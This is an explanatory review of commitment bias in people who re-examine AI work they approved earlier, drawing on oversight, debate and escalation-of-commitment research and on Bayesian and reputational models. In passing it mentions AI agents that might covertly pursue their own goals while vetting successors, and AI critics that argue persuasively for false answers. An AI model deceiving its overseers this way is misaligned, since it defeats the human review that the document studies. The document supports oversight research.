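# Commitment and consistency bias in people who review AI work they have already approved

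## What happens when a person reviews AI work a second time

Commitment bias is the tendency to judge something more favourably, or to discount evidence against it, because one has endorsed it. Researchers have studied it mainly in people who hire staff or invest money. It is relevant to AI because people now approve a great deal of AI work, and some later have to decide whether the approval was a mistake.

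Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an AI agent to write a function that calculates refunds for returned items. The engineer reads the code, runs some tests, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Four days later, a colleague writes a critique saying that the function mishandles refunds on discounted orders. If a customer bought three $20 items with $15 off the whole order, they paid $45, so the refund for one item should be $15, but the function pays $20.

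The engineer's approval is the first review. The second review is any later judgment of the same function, or of work that relies on it, such as a monthly revenue report. The colleague's critique may be correct, or it may be mistaken, because another part of the shop's software might subtract the discount before the function receives the price, and the colleague might not have looked there. A good second review determines whether the critique is correct. The question is whether having approved the function makes the engineer worse at determining this.

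*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of how people review code from AI agents, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a reviewer's experience. This finding concerns reviews of new code, so it doesn't show how people respond when someone challenges an approval they have already given.

### Where oversight needs people to change their minds

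Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people, or weaker AI models, judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents annotated errors for oversight research, describes most of these methods as ways to help a judge find mistakes. They achieve little if the judge finds a mistake and then explains it away.

Developers train and test AI models on raters' judgments of whether outputs are good or bad. Wrong judgments can make a model worse or make a poor one look good, so there is reason to have them reviewed. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which professional translators marked errors in machine translations. In a second pass, they received a completed set of marks, which they could delete, change or add to. Separate groups of raters agreed with each other more after the second pass, which the researchers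 took as a sign of better quality. Most of the gain came from finding errors that the first pass had missed.

Debate relies more openly on judges changing their minds. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer. The judge's verdict can serve as a reward in training, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Judges may already have opinions when a debate starts, and debate is useful only if good arguments can correct the wrong ones. They did so for the human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

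The same problem arises in incident investigations, where it is more uncomfortable. If the shop discovers that it has been losing money for a month, the engineer is the natural person to ask whether the refund function is responsible. The engineer knows as much as anyone about why the function passed review, but also has more reason than most to hope that the fault lies elsewhere.

Approved work also becomes the basis for further approvals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents gradually take over AI safety research. Each generation of agents works with human researchers to gather evidence that the next generation is not covertly pursuing its own goals. If the evidence looks good enough, the new generation goes into use and helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry about undetected errors, because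 training on human approval tends to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and a wrong safety assessment may do its damage before later research exposes it. Commitment bias would weaken the plan in another way. Even if someone found an error in time, the people who had approved the earlier generation might discount it, since accepting it would reopen every approval that followed.

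A second review can correct mistakes in the first. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. The graders at first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When they looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems all proved to be right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

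Experts did give up their own results in favour of a machine's, but the conditions made this easier. The answers were numerical, so somebody could recompute them. The first verdict on Astra's answers was a rejection, so nobody had to withdraw an approval. A mismatch between two numbers prompted the second look. If Astra had made the same mistake as the expert, the numbers would have agreed and the wrong answer would have passed.

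### Commitment bias and its neighbours

When an engineer has approved an AI-written function and defends it against a colleague's correct critique, commitment bias is one possible explanation. It implies that the same engineer would have accepted the critique if someone else had approved the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of AI models that monitor their own actions, uses "commitment bias" for people who put more and more into a failing course of action because they started it. That pattern is also called escalation of commitment, and it differs from the bias in judgment. An engineer who dismisses the critique as unconvincing has made a biased judgment, while escalation would be conceding the flaw and then spending two weeks patching the function when a rewrite would take a day.

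A person can show confirmation bias about work they have never approved, because the bias requires only an existing belief. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an inclination to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs and to undervalue information that conflicts with them. An engineer who has never seen the refund function, but who thinks highly of the agent that wrote it, might search the shop's records for refunds that came out right and stop there. The engineer who approved the function may well do the same, and an observer would see no difference between them.

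Automation bias means accepting a machine's output with too little checking because a machine produced it. The EU's AI Act mentions it by name. The provision, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much. In the refund example, this bias would do most of its harm in the first review, when the engineer skims the code because the agent is usually right. If a human had written the function, automation bias should disappear but commitment bias should remain. According to Recchia and colleagues, researchers have rarely studied automation bias or confirmation bias in scalable oversight, although both have a large literature elsewhere.

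Anchoring is a pull toward a value or verdict that a person has already seen, whoever gave it. A second engineer who opens the file and sees "approved" at the top may lean toward approval without having any stake in it. Angelovski, Brandts and Sola (2014), in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, found something similar in a simulated workplace in the laboratory. Managers favoured the employees they had hired, and co-workers who had played no part in the hiring favoured them too. The manager's decision may have anchored the co-workers, or they may have wanted to agree with the manager.

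Choice-supportive bias leads people to remember an option as better, or later rate it higher, because they chose it. In *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) review studies in which people misremember information in ways that favor the option they chose or make the rejected ones look worse. The engineer might sincerely recall testing discounted orders when the tests covered only full-price ones. This can happen before the engineer sees any critique, and it would make the critique seem weaker than it is.

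In sunk-cost reasoning, people treat what they have already spent and cannot get back as a reason to continue. Three weeks of other work may now depend on the refund function. That time is gone whatever the engineer decides, so it should not count in favour of keeping the function, but people often let it count. A newcomer who inherits the project could be just as reluctant to give the function up without having approved anything. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists personal responsibility for the earlier decision as one of several contributors to escalation, along with a preference for that decision and a greater willingness to take risks when facing losses. It also notes that few experiments have tested responsibility when participants' choices had real consequences.

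### When keeping a verdict is reasonable

An engineer who rejects the critique is not necessarily biased, because the first review was also evidence. If the engineer ran forty test orders, including a dozen with discounts, and checked each payout by hand, a colleague's quick reading of the code should not immediately overturn the approval. If none of the test orders had a discount, the approval is almost no evidence that the code handles discounts correctly, however careful the review was otherwise. How much the engineer should change their mind depends on how reliable the first review was compared with the critique, a relationship that can be stated precisely in formal models.

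*FindTheFlaws* reports that people who saw AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries than people working unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that AI critics can also hallucinate problems that do not exist. An engineer who accepted every complaint would never show commitment bias, but would regularly break working code.

The number of changed verdicts is of little use by itself, because it includes both corrections, where a wrong verdict is changed to a right one, and harmful reversals, where a right verdict is changed to a wrong one. Anyone who wants to know whether reviewers are too stubborn has to count the two separately, which requires knowing which of the original verdicts were wrong.

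### A comparison that would isolate the bias

The translation study compared how people treat their own earlier verdicts with how they treat other people's. For each document, one translator, chosen at random, got their own marks back, while two others exchanged theirs. The translators did not learn whose marks they had received. They deleted 10.9% of their own earlier marks and 25.3% of other people's in the Chinese-English texts, and 10.2% and 20.9% in the English-German texts.

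Riley and colleagues interpret these gaps as ordinary agreement with oneself, which explains them at least as well as commitment bias does. A translator who finds a phrase clumsy in the first pass will probably find it clumsy in the second, even with no loyalty to the earlier mark. The translators were also quite willing to add to their earlier marks. The new errors they marked equaled 30% of their original number in one language pair and 41% in the other. Because a person's own verdicts differ in content from other people's, a comparison of this kind mixes the effects of commitment and taste.

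A better test would show every reviewer the same refund function and the same critique, and vary only the approval. It would randomly assign reviewers to three groups: those who approved the function themselves some days before, those who hear that a colleague approved it, and those who know of no approval. The third group consists of fresh reviewers, who neither gave the first verdict nor have seen it.

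Suppose the critique is correct, and after reading it, 80% of fresh reviewers reject the function, compared with 70% of those who know a colleague approved it and 55% of those who approved it themselves. The 10-point gap between the first two groups measures the influence of knowing a verdict, and the 15-point gap between the last two measures personal commitment. A study without the middle group would find a 25-point gap but would not show how much of it came from the act of approving. The trial would also need a version with a false critique, because approvers may resist bad objections as firmly as good ones, and that stubbornness would sometimes help.

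Such a trial would be hard to run. An experimenter can assign people to review a function but cannot make them sincerely approve it. If those who reject it drop out, the remaining approvers all liked the function from the start, while the other groups still include people who would have rejected it. Using a flaw so well hidden that nearly everyone approves the function would reduce this problem. The approvers have also read the code before, so the other groups need equal time with it. Approvers know how thorough their own first review was, but people told that a colleague approved the function don't know whether the colleague studied it for an hour or glanced at it. Unless they are told what the colleague's review consisted of, part of the difference between the groups could come from approvers reasonably trusting a review they know more about. The trial would also need enough reviewers to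 detect a difference that may be modest.

Older experiments contain parts of this design. Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in Performance Ratings*, asked 210 participants to choose one of two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, the participants rated the performance of the person they had chosen, the person they had rejected, or a third person whose application they had never seen. Ratings of the chosen candidate were biased upward, but ratings of the rejected candidate were not biased downward. Ratings of the third person provide a baseline with no earlier decision about the person being rated, as the fresh reviewers' ratings would. But nobody rated a candidate whom a colleague had chosen, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of making a choice from the effect of knowing about one.

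Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, came closer to keeping the content constant. Their participants solved five logic puzzles and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the puzzles again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. For one puzzle, the researchers presented the participant's own argument as the other person's, next to a false reminder of what the participant had answered. This method comes from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice and go on to defend the replacement.

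In the first experiment, 47% of participants said afterwards that they had not noticed the swap. Of these, 56% rejected their own argument, as did 58% in a second experiment. They rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones (66% against 41% in the first experiment). People evidently can find faults in their own reasoning when they think it is someone else's. However, the swap hid who had written the argument, and participants were also told that they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues hold that people examine an argument most thoroughly when they disagree with its conclusion, so disagreement may explain the extra rigour as much as the loss of ownership does.

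## Models of how an earlier verdict changes the reading of new evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives exactly how much a critique should lower an engineer's confidence. An engineer who is 95% sure that the refund function is sound puts the odds at 19 to 1. If an objection is three times as likely to arise when the function is faulty as when it is sound, the engineer should divide those odds by three.

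The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, because independent pieces of evidence add up. The engineer starts at 2.94, and each objection subtracts 1.10. One objection leaves the engineer 86% sure, two leave 68%, and three leave 41%. So three independent objections, each fairly weak, should change the mind of someone who began almost certain. If three colleagues repeat the same AI-written critique, it counts as one objection, and the engineer should be 86% sure.

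Suppose the engineer gives each objection half its proper weight, subtracting 0.55 instead of 1.10. Confidence is still 55% after five objections and drops below 50% only with the sixth.

Approving the function could also raise the engineer's initial confidence. If the tests justified 80% confidence, two objections should be enough to reverse the verdict. An engineer whose approval has raised that to 95% will need three, even if they weigh each one correctly. A colleague who sees only that the engineer is slow to change their mind can't tell whether the engineer started out too confident or gave the objections too little weight.

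People can also make the opposite mistake of giving too little weight to what they believed before, which *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models. If the engineer halves the starting log-odds, 95% becomes 81%. A passed test that is twice as likely if the function is sound then raises confidence to only 90%, so the engineer is less sure after the good news than before it. An engineer who halved both the starting log-odds and the weight of every objection would change the verdict at the third objection, as would someone who made neither mistake. The number of objections a reviewer withstands therefore measures, at most, how they weigh new evidence relative to their earlier belief.

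### When contrary evidence looks like support

A reviewer who only underweights objections will still correct a mistaken approval once enough of them accumulate. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model confirmation bias as an error that more evidence may not correct. A person deciding between two hypotheses receives a series of signals, each pointing to the true one with probability θ. Once the person leans toward one hypothesis, they have probability q of misreading each contrary signal as support for it. They don't know that they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as they perceive them.

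Suppose the function is faulty, the engineer believes it is sound, and θ, the chance that a signal is correct, is 0.7. Of every 100 signals, about 70 point to a fault and 30 to soundness. If q, the chance of misreading a signal that contradicts the engineer's belief, is 0.2, the engineer misreads 14 of the 70 and perceives 56 signals against the function and 44 for it. The engineer still tends to reach the right answer, though slowly. If q is 0.4, the engineer misreads 28 and perceives 42 against and 58 for, so more evidence tends to make the engineer surer of the wrong answer.

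The threshold is the value of q at which the engineer perceives support and opposition at equal rates. The engineer perceives support at a rate of (1 − θ) + θq and opposition at a rate of θ(1 − q). Support exceeds opposition when 2θq > 2θ − 1, or q > 1 − 1/(2θ). When θ is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.29.

Above the threshold, a lucky run of contrary signals may still lead the engineer to abandon a mistaken verdict. Suppose q is again 0.4 and the engineer has so far perceived three more supporting signals than contrary ones, which corresponds to 93% confidence. The chance that the engineer ever returns to 50% confidence is (0.42/0.58)³, or 38%. In the other 62% of cases, the engineer never returns to 50%, however much evidence arrives. With q = 0.2, the engineer always returns to 50%, but this takes 25 signals on average, compared with 7.5 for someone who misreads nothing.

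Better evidence raises the threshold, from 0.17 when θ is 0.6 to 0.44 when θ is 0.9. A colleague who wants to change the engineer's mind will therefore do better to show one discounted order that visibly pays out too much than to offer many doubtful comments. The model holds q fixed however clear the evidence is, but in practice a failed test is probably harder to misread than an opinion, which would increase the advantage of showing the order.

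Rabin and Schrag also find that such a person is overconfident in general. Someone who knew about the misreading would always assign the favoured hypothesis a lower probability than the person does, and the hypothesis may even be more likely wrong than right.

The model does not take into account whether a person approved the function. To represent commitment bias, it would need a higher q for people who approved the work than for people who are equally convinced of it but did not approve it. Experiments are needed to test whether q differs in this way.

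### Keeping a verdict for the sake of consistency

An engineer can also understand the critique and uphold the approval anyway. Eyster (2002), in *Rationalizing the Past*, models people who dislike knowing that a different past choice would have left them better off, and who therefore act in ways that make the past choice look right. He uses the economist Richard Thaler's example of a family who have paid $40 for tickets to a basketball game. The game is worth $80 to them, but it snows that day, and getting there would cost them $100 in trouble. They would lose $60 overall by going, but only the $40 by staying at home.

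The family should stay at home, but then buying the tickets was a mistake, because without tickets they would have lost nothing. If they go, the purchase was necessary and they have nothing to regret. Eyster gives money a weight of α and regret a weight of β. The family's weighted loss is 40α + 40β if they stay at home and 60α if they go, so they drive through the snow whenever α is less than 2β, which means that a dollar of regret bothers them more than half as much as a lost dollar.

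Eyster names conditions for this motive to matter that also apply to reviewing. The person must have had a real choice the first time, so an engineer whose employer requires approval of anything that passes the tests has nothing to justify. The right choice must have been uncertain, because otherwise the person would have made it. The later action must also be able to make the earlier one look better. Patching the refund function for two weeks might make its approval look better, whereas rewriting it would mean admitting that the approval was wrong. The same motive can make people stick to a rejection, since in Eyster's model someone who invested too little at first goes on investing too little.

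The family in Eyster's example judge the snow correctly, but their preferences are distorted, so the model explains escalation of commitment better than it explains biased judgment. A later version, *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021), also predicts that sunk costs affect later choices. In *An Axiomatic Model of Cognitive Dissonance* (Yang, 2025), beliefs change instead. A person makes a choice that others can observe, privately distorts their own beliefs to ease the discomfort it leaves, and then makes a second observable choice. Under this model, the engineer sincerely thinks the critique is weak by the time of the second review.

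### Keeping a verdict for the sake of reputation

Other economists argue that people stay consistent because of what changing their minds would reveal about them. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, consider a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. At first, a bold move suggests that the manager has good information, so the manager overreacts to new information. Later, a large change suggests that earlier decisions were wrong, so the manager reacts too little. If reviewers behave the same way, they would state their first verdict too strongly and then revise it too little when new evidence appears.

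In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) give an exact condition under which people stand by a verdict they no longer believe. Applied to reviewing, their model has strong reviewers, who always know the right verdict, and weak ones, who receive an imperfect signal before each review. Strong reviewers never need to change a verdict, so colleagues conclude that anyone who changes one is weak. A weak reviewer gains 1 from giving the right verdict and loses β if colleagues are certain that the reviewer is weak.

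Let α now stand for the proportion of reviewers who are strong. If a weak reviewer upholds an approval, colleagues can't tell them apart from other reviewers and believe they are strong with probability α. Changing the verdict reduces that probability to zero, so consistency is worth αβ to the reviewer. But upholding the approval lowers the chance of a correct verdict by 1 − 2l, where l is the probability, given everything the reviewer has learned, that the approval was right. The reviewer upholds the approval when αβ is at least 1 − 2l.

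Suppose a weak reviewer's first signal is right 60% of the time and pointed to approval, while the second is right 80% of the time and points to a fault. The chance that the approval was right is now only 27%, so upholding it instead of retracting lowers the chance of a correct verdict by 0.45. If half of all reviewers are strong, the weak reviewer will still uphold the approval when β, the weight placed on reputation, is at least 0.91. If 80% are strong, a β of 0.57 is enough, because a reviewer loses more reputation by retracting when the team thinks highly of its reviewers.

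*Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change* (Li, 2007) shows that a change of mind can signal ability rather than weakness. In the model, an expert gives an early report and a later one, and then the truth comes out. If the information of able experts improves faster than that of mediocre ones, able experts have more reason to trust their later information and report it. Mediocre experts gamble on repeating their first report, because being right twice earns the best reputation. When the client's decision depends heavily on accuracy, an expert who has changed their mind is more likely to be able than one who has not, even before anyone knows the truth.

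Li also compares ways of asking for the expert's reports. If the client asks only for a final report, the expert has no earlier position to defend, but the client loses whatever the expert learned early on. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't recover that information, since the expert can give the final view twice.

### What private verdicts could reveal

These accounts make different predictions about a second review that nobody else will see. Privacy should remove the bias if the engineer upheld the approval only to impress colleagues, but should make no difference if the engineer misread the critique. The bias would also survive if it came from regret, as in Eyster's account, since people can regret a decision in private. A bet on whether the function overpays could distinguish misreading from regret. An engineer who misread the critique would bet that the function doesn't overpay,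 while one who understood the critique but hated to waste the approval would bet that it does.

Falk and Zimmermann's account fits less neatly, because it allows reviewers to be their own audience. People forget the reasons they had but remember what they did, so they may judge their own ability by whether their decisions were consistent. Such a reviewer would defend an approval even if no one else knew about it. Falk and Zimmermann's later experiments give some support to both versions, the one where the audience is other people and the one where it is oneself. In *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), people associated consistency with skill and valued it in others, which led those others to behave more consistently. In *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), writing down a first estimate made people's final beliefs less accurate, and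 the researchers attribute this to an internal desire for consistency.

If the bias persists when reviewers judge in private, concern for colleagues' opinions can't be the whole explanation, but reviewers may still be misreading the new evidence or protecting their self-image. Paying them for accuracy might help separate these two explanations. A large enough payment should outweigh concern for self-image, but it would reduce misreading only if reviewers can read more carefully when they try.

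### A test based on falling confidence

Researchers can look for faulty weighing without knowing what a reviewer should have concluded in each case. The method relies on a theorem that Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. If someone updates correctly, their average confidence in a true claim never falls as evidence arrives. Their average confidence in a false claim should therefore never rise, and it should fall if the evidence is informative. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) also credits the statistician I. J. Good, who published on the question in 1965.

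Let p be the reviewer's confidence that a claim is true before seeing the evidence, and π their confidence afterward. If the reviewer updates correctly, the average of π is p. When the reviewer ends at 90%, they expect 90% of such claims to be true. High values of π are therefore more common when the claim is true, and the average of π for true claims is p + V/p, where V is the variance of π. For the overall average to remain p, the average for false claims must be p − V/(1 − p), which is below p whenever the evidence can change the reviewer's confidence.

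If reviewers are 80% sure that a function is sound, and know that critics object to 60% of faulty functions and 20% of sound ones, an objection should lower their confidence to 57% and the absence of one should raise it to 89%. Across faulty functions, their average confidence should fall from 80% to 70%. If average confidence rises instead, the reviewers are not weighing the evidence correctly.

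Bias has to be judged by the average change in reviewers' confidence, because correct reasoning often leads individuals astray. Francetich and Kreps give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded so that it lands on five one time in five. If it is loaded, there is still an 80% chance that her next throw will not be a five, which will make her slightly more confident that the die is fair. A five is less likely but would change her confidence more, so if the die is loaded, her expected confidence that it is loaded rises from 10% to 10.06%. In the same way, a few reviewers becoming more confident in a faulty function is not evidence of bias.

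The test can miss substantial bias. If reviewers gave the objections, and their absence, half the proper weight, their average confidence in faulty functions would still fall to 76%, though not as far as it should. If they mistook 40% of objections for reassurance, it would fall to 77%. It would rise only if they misread more than 53%. The test also misses inflated starting confidence, because the theorem holds whatever the person believed at first. Reviewers who became too confident after approving the work, but weighed later evidence fairly, would pass.

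A failed test shows that reviewers are weighing the evidence wrongly, but not why. They may be defending their earlier verdict, trusting anything a machine writes, or counting one argument several times. The theorem also assumes that they know how informative the evidence is, so an AI system that argued for false answers more skilfully than they expected could raise their confidence even if they had no commitment to their earlier verdict. Experiments in which people endorse an AI answer and then examine it provide data for this test, but attributing a failure to the endorsement requires a comparison with people who endorsed nothing, as in the three-group design.

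Other tests do not require knowing which claims are false. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) test whether a language model's starting confidence predicts which way its confidence will move, by regressing the change in confidence on the starting confidence. Correct updating should give a slope of zero, and a positive slope means the model tends to move further toward whatever it already favoured. They call this belief entrenchment and define it as a statistical property.

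Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the fact that people who update correctly must, on average, become more certain as their beliefs move. Someone who becomes very confident though their beliefs have hardly moved is suspect, as is someone who keeps changing their mind and remains unsure. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) checks AI agents for both patterns, treating too little movement as entrenchment and too much as over-reaction.

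For studying approvals, however, these tests have a drawback that the falling-confidence test avoids. If approving an output makes reviewers 95% sure when 80% would be right, fair evidence will predictably lower their confidence, and the slope may suggest over-reaction even though they weigh every objection correctly. Random error in reported confidence has a similar effect, because someone who happens to give too high a figure the first time will probably give a lower one the second time. That drop can hide real entrenchment.

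### Why second reviews find fewer faults

Many organisations record how many faults reviewers found in each review, but not how confident the reviewers were. Comparing the detection rates of the first and second reviews can be misleading. Suppose a batch of AI-written code contains 50 easy faults, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they catch 30% of the time. In the first review, they would find 45 easy faults and 15 hard ones, a total of 60.

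Suppose a piece of AI work has 100 faults, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and a reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The first review finds 60 faults and leaves 5 easy and 35 hard. A second review that is exactly as good will find, on average, 4.5 of the easy ones and 10.5 of the hard ones, or 15 of the remaining 40. The catch rate falls from 60% to 37.5% without any bias, because the first review removed most of the easy faults.

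If a commitment bias also halves the chance of catching each fault the second time, the second review finds 7.5 faults, a rate of about 19%. Anyone who compared this with the first review's 60% would blame the bias for a drop of 41 percentage points, when it caused only 19 of them.

| | Faults present | Unbiased reviewer finds | Biased reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 100 | 60 | 60 |
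| Second review | 40 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Both reviews | 100 | 75 | 67.5 |

An organisation cannot detect the bias from the two catch rates alone, however large the bias is. If 51 of the 100 faults were obvious to everyone and reviewers caught the other 49 about 19% of the time, unbiased reviewers would also find 60% of the faults in the first review and 19% of the remaining faults in the second. To tell the two explanations apart, the organisation would have to give the same 40 leftover faults to fresh reviewers. In the original example, fresh reviewers would find 15, which is 7.5 more than the original reviewers found, and that difference would be the effect of the bias.

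Even that comparison assumes that a reviewer who missed a fault once is as likely to catch it as anyone else. Suppose instead that reviewers catch hard faults 30% of the time because 30% of them understand that kind of fault and always notice it, while the rest never do. An engineer who doesn't know how discounts work will then miss the refund fault every time. Reviewers returning to their own approvals would find only the 4.5 easy faults, and fresh reviewers would still find 15. The gap would be larger than the one produced by halving detection, even without commitment bias. Showing reviewers a critique that identifies the fault reduces this problem, since they then only have to judge whether the critique is right.

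## Laboratory experiments on sticking with one's own decision

To test whether making a decision changes how people later judge it, experimenters have to compare people who made it with people who inherited it. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw published the best-known such comparison, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, in 1976, and researchers still use versions of the case he gave participants.

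Staw asked 240 business students to act as the finance executive of Adams & Smith, a fictional company whose profits had been falling for years. The company could put $10 million of research money into either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Half of the students studied the accounts and chose the division themselves, while the other half read that a previous executive had chosen it. All of them then saw accounts for the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division chosen the first time.

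| | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Student had chosen the division | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Previous executive had chosen it | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave the division $3.64 million more than students who had inherited it. After good results, the difference was only $0.83 million. Staw attributed this to self-justification. He argued that people who feel responsible for a failure want to show that they were right, which a recovery would do. Other researchers proposed that people who made the choice see the bad results as their own loss, and that people facing a loss take bigger risks to win it back.

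The evidence of bias is the difference between the amounts given by two groups of students who saw the same accounts. The experiment can't show that $13.07 million was too much, because nobody knows how much a struggling division should get, and it may well need money more than a healthy one does.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Later results have been mixed. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the condition in which Staw's participants had allocated the most money, where people had made the first decision themselves and it had turned out badly. They found no escalation. Some participants cut the division's funds and others split the money about equally. But Singer and Singer tested only that condition, so they could not compare these participants with people who had inherited the decision.

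The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's database of replications lists two attempts to repeat Staw's study. Białek and colleagues (2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. The database records the result of the other attempt, from 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw's findings.

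Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined the question using the standard protocols of experimental economics. They varied whether a participant had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a gain or a loss. Participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. Bad news and a loss always came together in Staw's case, but the engineer who approved the refund function could learn that it overpays customers and lose no money personally.

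Escalation also has causes other than personal responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that it could occur without them. Sleesman and colleagues (2012) likewise concluded from a meta-analysis of decades of research that several distinct factors contribute. They also criticized researchers for concentrating on projects and individual psychology and neglecting social causes.

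The most useful effect sizes come from *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012), which reports four experiments with a German version of the Adams & Smith case. In three of them, participants could give up to €20 million to a failing division. Those who had chosen the division gave it €1.4 million, €2.8 million and €2.3 million more than those who had inherited it. These differences are between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation.

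In the remaining experiment, participants had €8 million to allocate and first had to request reports about the division, which they never got to read. After bad results, those who had chosen the division gave it €3.74 million and those who had inherited it gave €3.60 million. The effect had almost disappeared, apparently because of a small change in procedure. Making the original decision does seem to raise later investment in many versions of the case, but by less than Staw found, and not reliably.

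### A fair search followed by an unfair reading

Schultze and colleagues traced researchers' long-held belief that people who have made a failing decision look for information that flatters it mostly to one study, by Conlon and Parks (1987), with only 12 participants in each condition. In that study, people responsible for a failure preferred information about the project's past, which Conlon and Parks took as a search for excuses. But the item these participants chose most often explained why earlier projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone deciding whether to continue would want to know. When Schultze and colleagues asked other people to rate the items, they rated this one the most useful for making a good decision.

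They then tested, under better conditions, whether people search for information in a biased way. In their first experiment, participants could request an expert's report that defended the original investment or one that criticised it. Among participants whose division had failed, 39% of those who had chosen the investment themselves asked for the defence, compared with 30% of those who had inherited it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most people in both groups asked for the criticism.

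The second experiment created conditions that strongly favored the bias. Participants who made the first choice believed the researchers would show their photograph and decisions at a scientific conference. They could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half recommending further investment and half advising against it. They chose almost equal numbers of each, as did the participants who had inherited the decision.

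In the third experiment, 164 participants who had either made or inherited an investment decision chose four of eight reports and rated each from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. Both groups chose a balanced mix of reports for and against investing. Twenty other people, who had no investment decision to make, had already rated the same reports to provide a neutral baseline. Participants who had inherited the decision gave ratings close to this baseline. Those who had made it rated reports that favoured investing higher and reports that opposed it lower, by an average of 0.40 points per report.

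The fourth experiment is closest to the engineer's situation, because participants were given the evidence and didn't have to look for it. All 204 received two reports in favour of investing and two against. Schultze and colleagues also varied the quality of the reports. Some made a coherent economic case, while others relied on weak and contradictory arguments, such as the claim that a weak dollar tied to the Argentine peso had caused a crisis in European exports.

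The two groups again rated the reports differently, this time by 0.48 points. Coherent reports scored about 2.4 points higher than poor ones, so having made the decision shifted ratings about a fifth as much as the quality of the report did. It had a larger effect on funding. Participants who had chosen the division gave it €2.3 million more than those who had not, about the same increase as when the supporting reports were coherent rather than poor.

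Better reports influenced people who had made the decision about as much as they influenced the other group. A strong critique should therefore still help to change the mind of an engineer who approved the work, though that engineer may remain somewhat more favourable to the function than a colleague who reads the same critique.

It is less clear which group judged the reports badly. In the fourth experiment, people who had chosen the division were close to the neutral baseline, at 0.17 points in favour of investing, which could be chance. Those who had inherited it leaned 0.31 points against investing. Schultze and colleagues suggest that these figures understate the bias in favour of investing, because the people who set the baseline had rated the opposing reports slightly higher, but that difference could also be chance. Someone who takes over another person's failing project may be too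 ready to condemn it. A team that uses fresh reviewers to measure commitment bias should therefore also check whether their verdicts are correct, rather than assume so whenever they disagree with the original reviewer.

The ratings explain only part of the escalation. When Schultze and colleagues controlled for them statistically, the link between making the decision and investing more shrank by about a third in the third experiment and by nearly two fifths in the fourth. Some participants may also have first decided how much to invest and then rated the reports to match. In the fourth experiment, the quality of the reports influenced the investment, which makes this less likely to be the full explanation but doesn't prove that the biased ratings caused the extra spending.

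Participants in these experiments looked at evidence from both sides without being told to, but those who had made the decision still weighed it differently. A common remedy for one-sided thinking, making people look at both sides, may therefore not be enough for a reviewer. If a colleague gives the engineer a critique, the engineer doesn't have to search for one but must still decide how credible it is.

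### The opinion behind the choice

Staw's design and most later versions share a weakness. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, while people who inherit the choice may have preferred the other. The two groups therefore differ in their opinions as well as in their responsibility.

Suppose that making the choice has no effect, and that people give a failing division €12 million if they preferred it at the start and €7 million if they preferred the other one. Everyone who chose the division preferred it, so this group gives €12 million on average. If half of those who inherited it would have picked the other division, their average is €9.5 million. The gap of €2.5 million is as large as those in the real experiments, even though commitment did not cause it.

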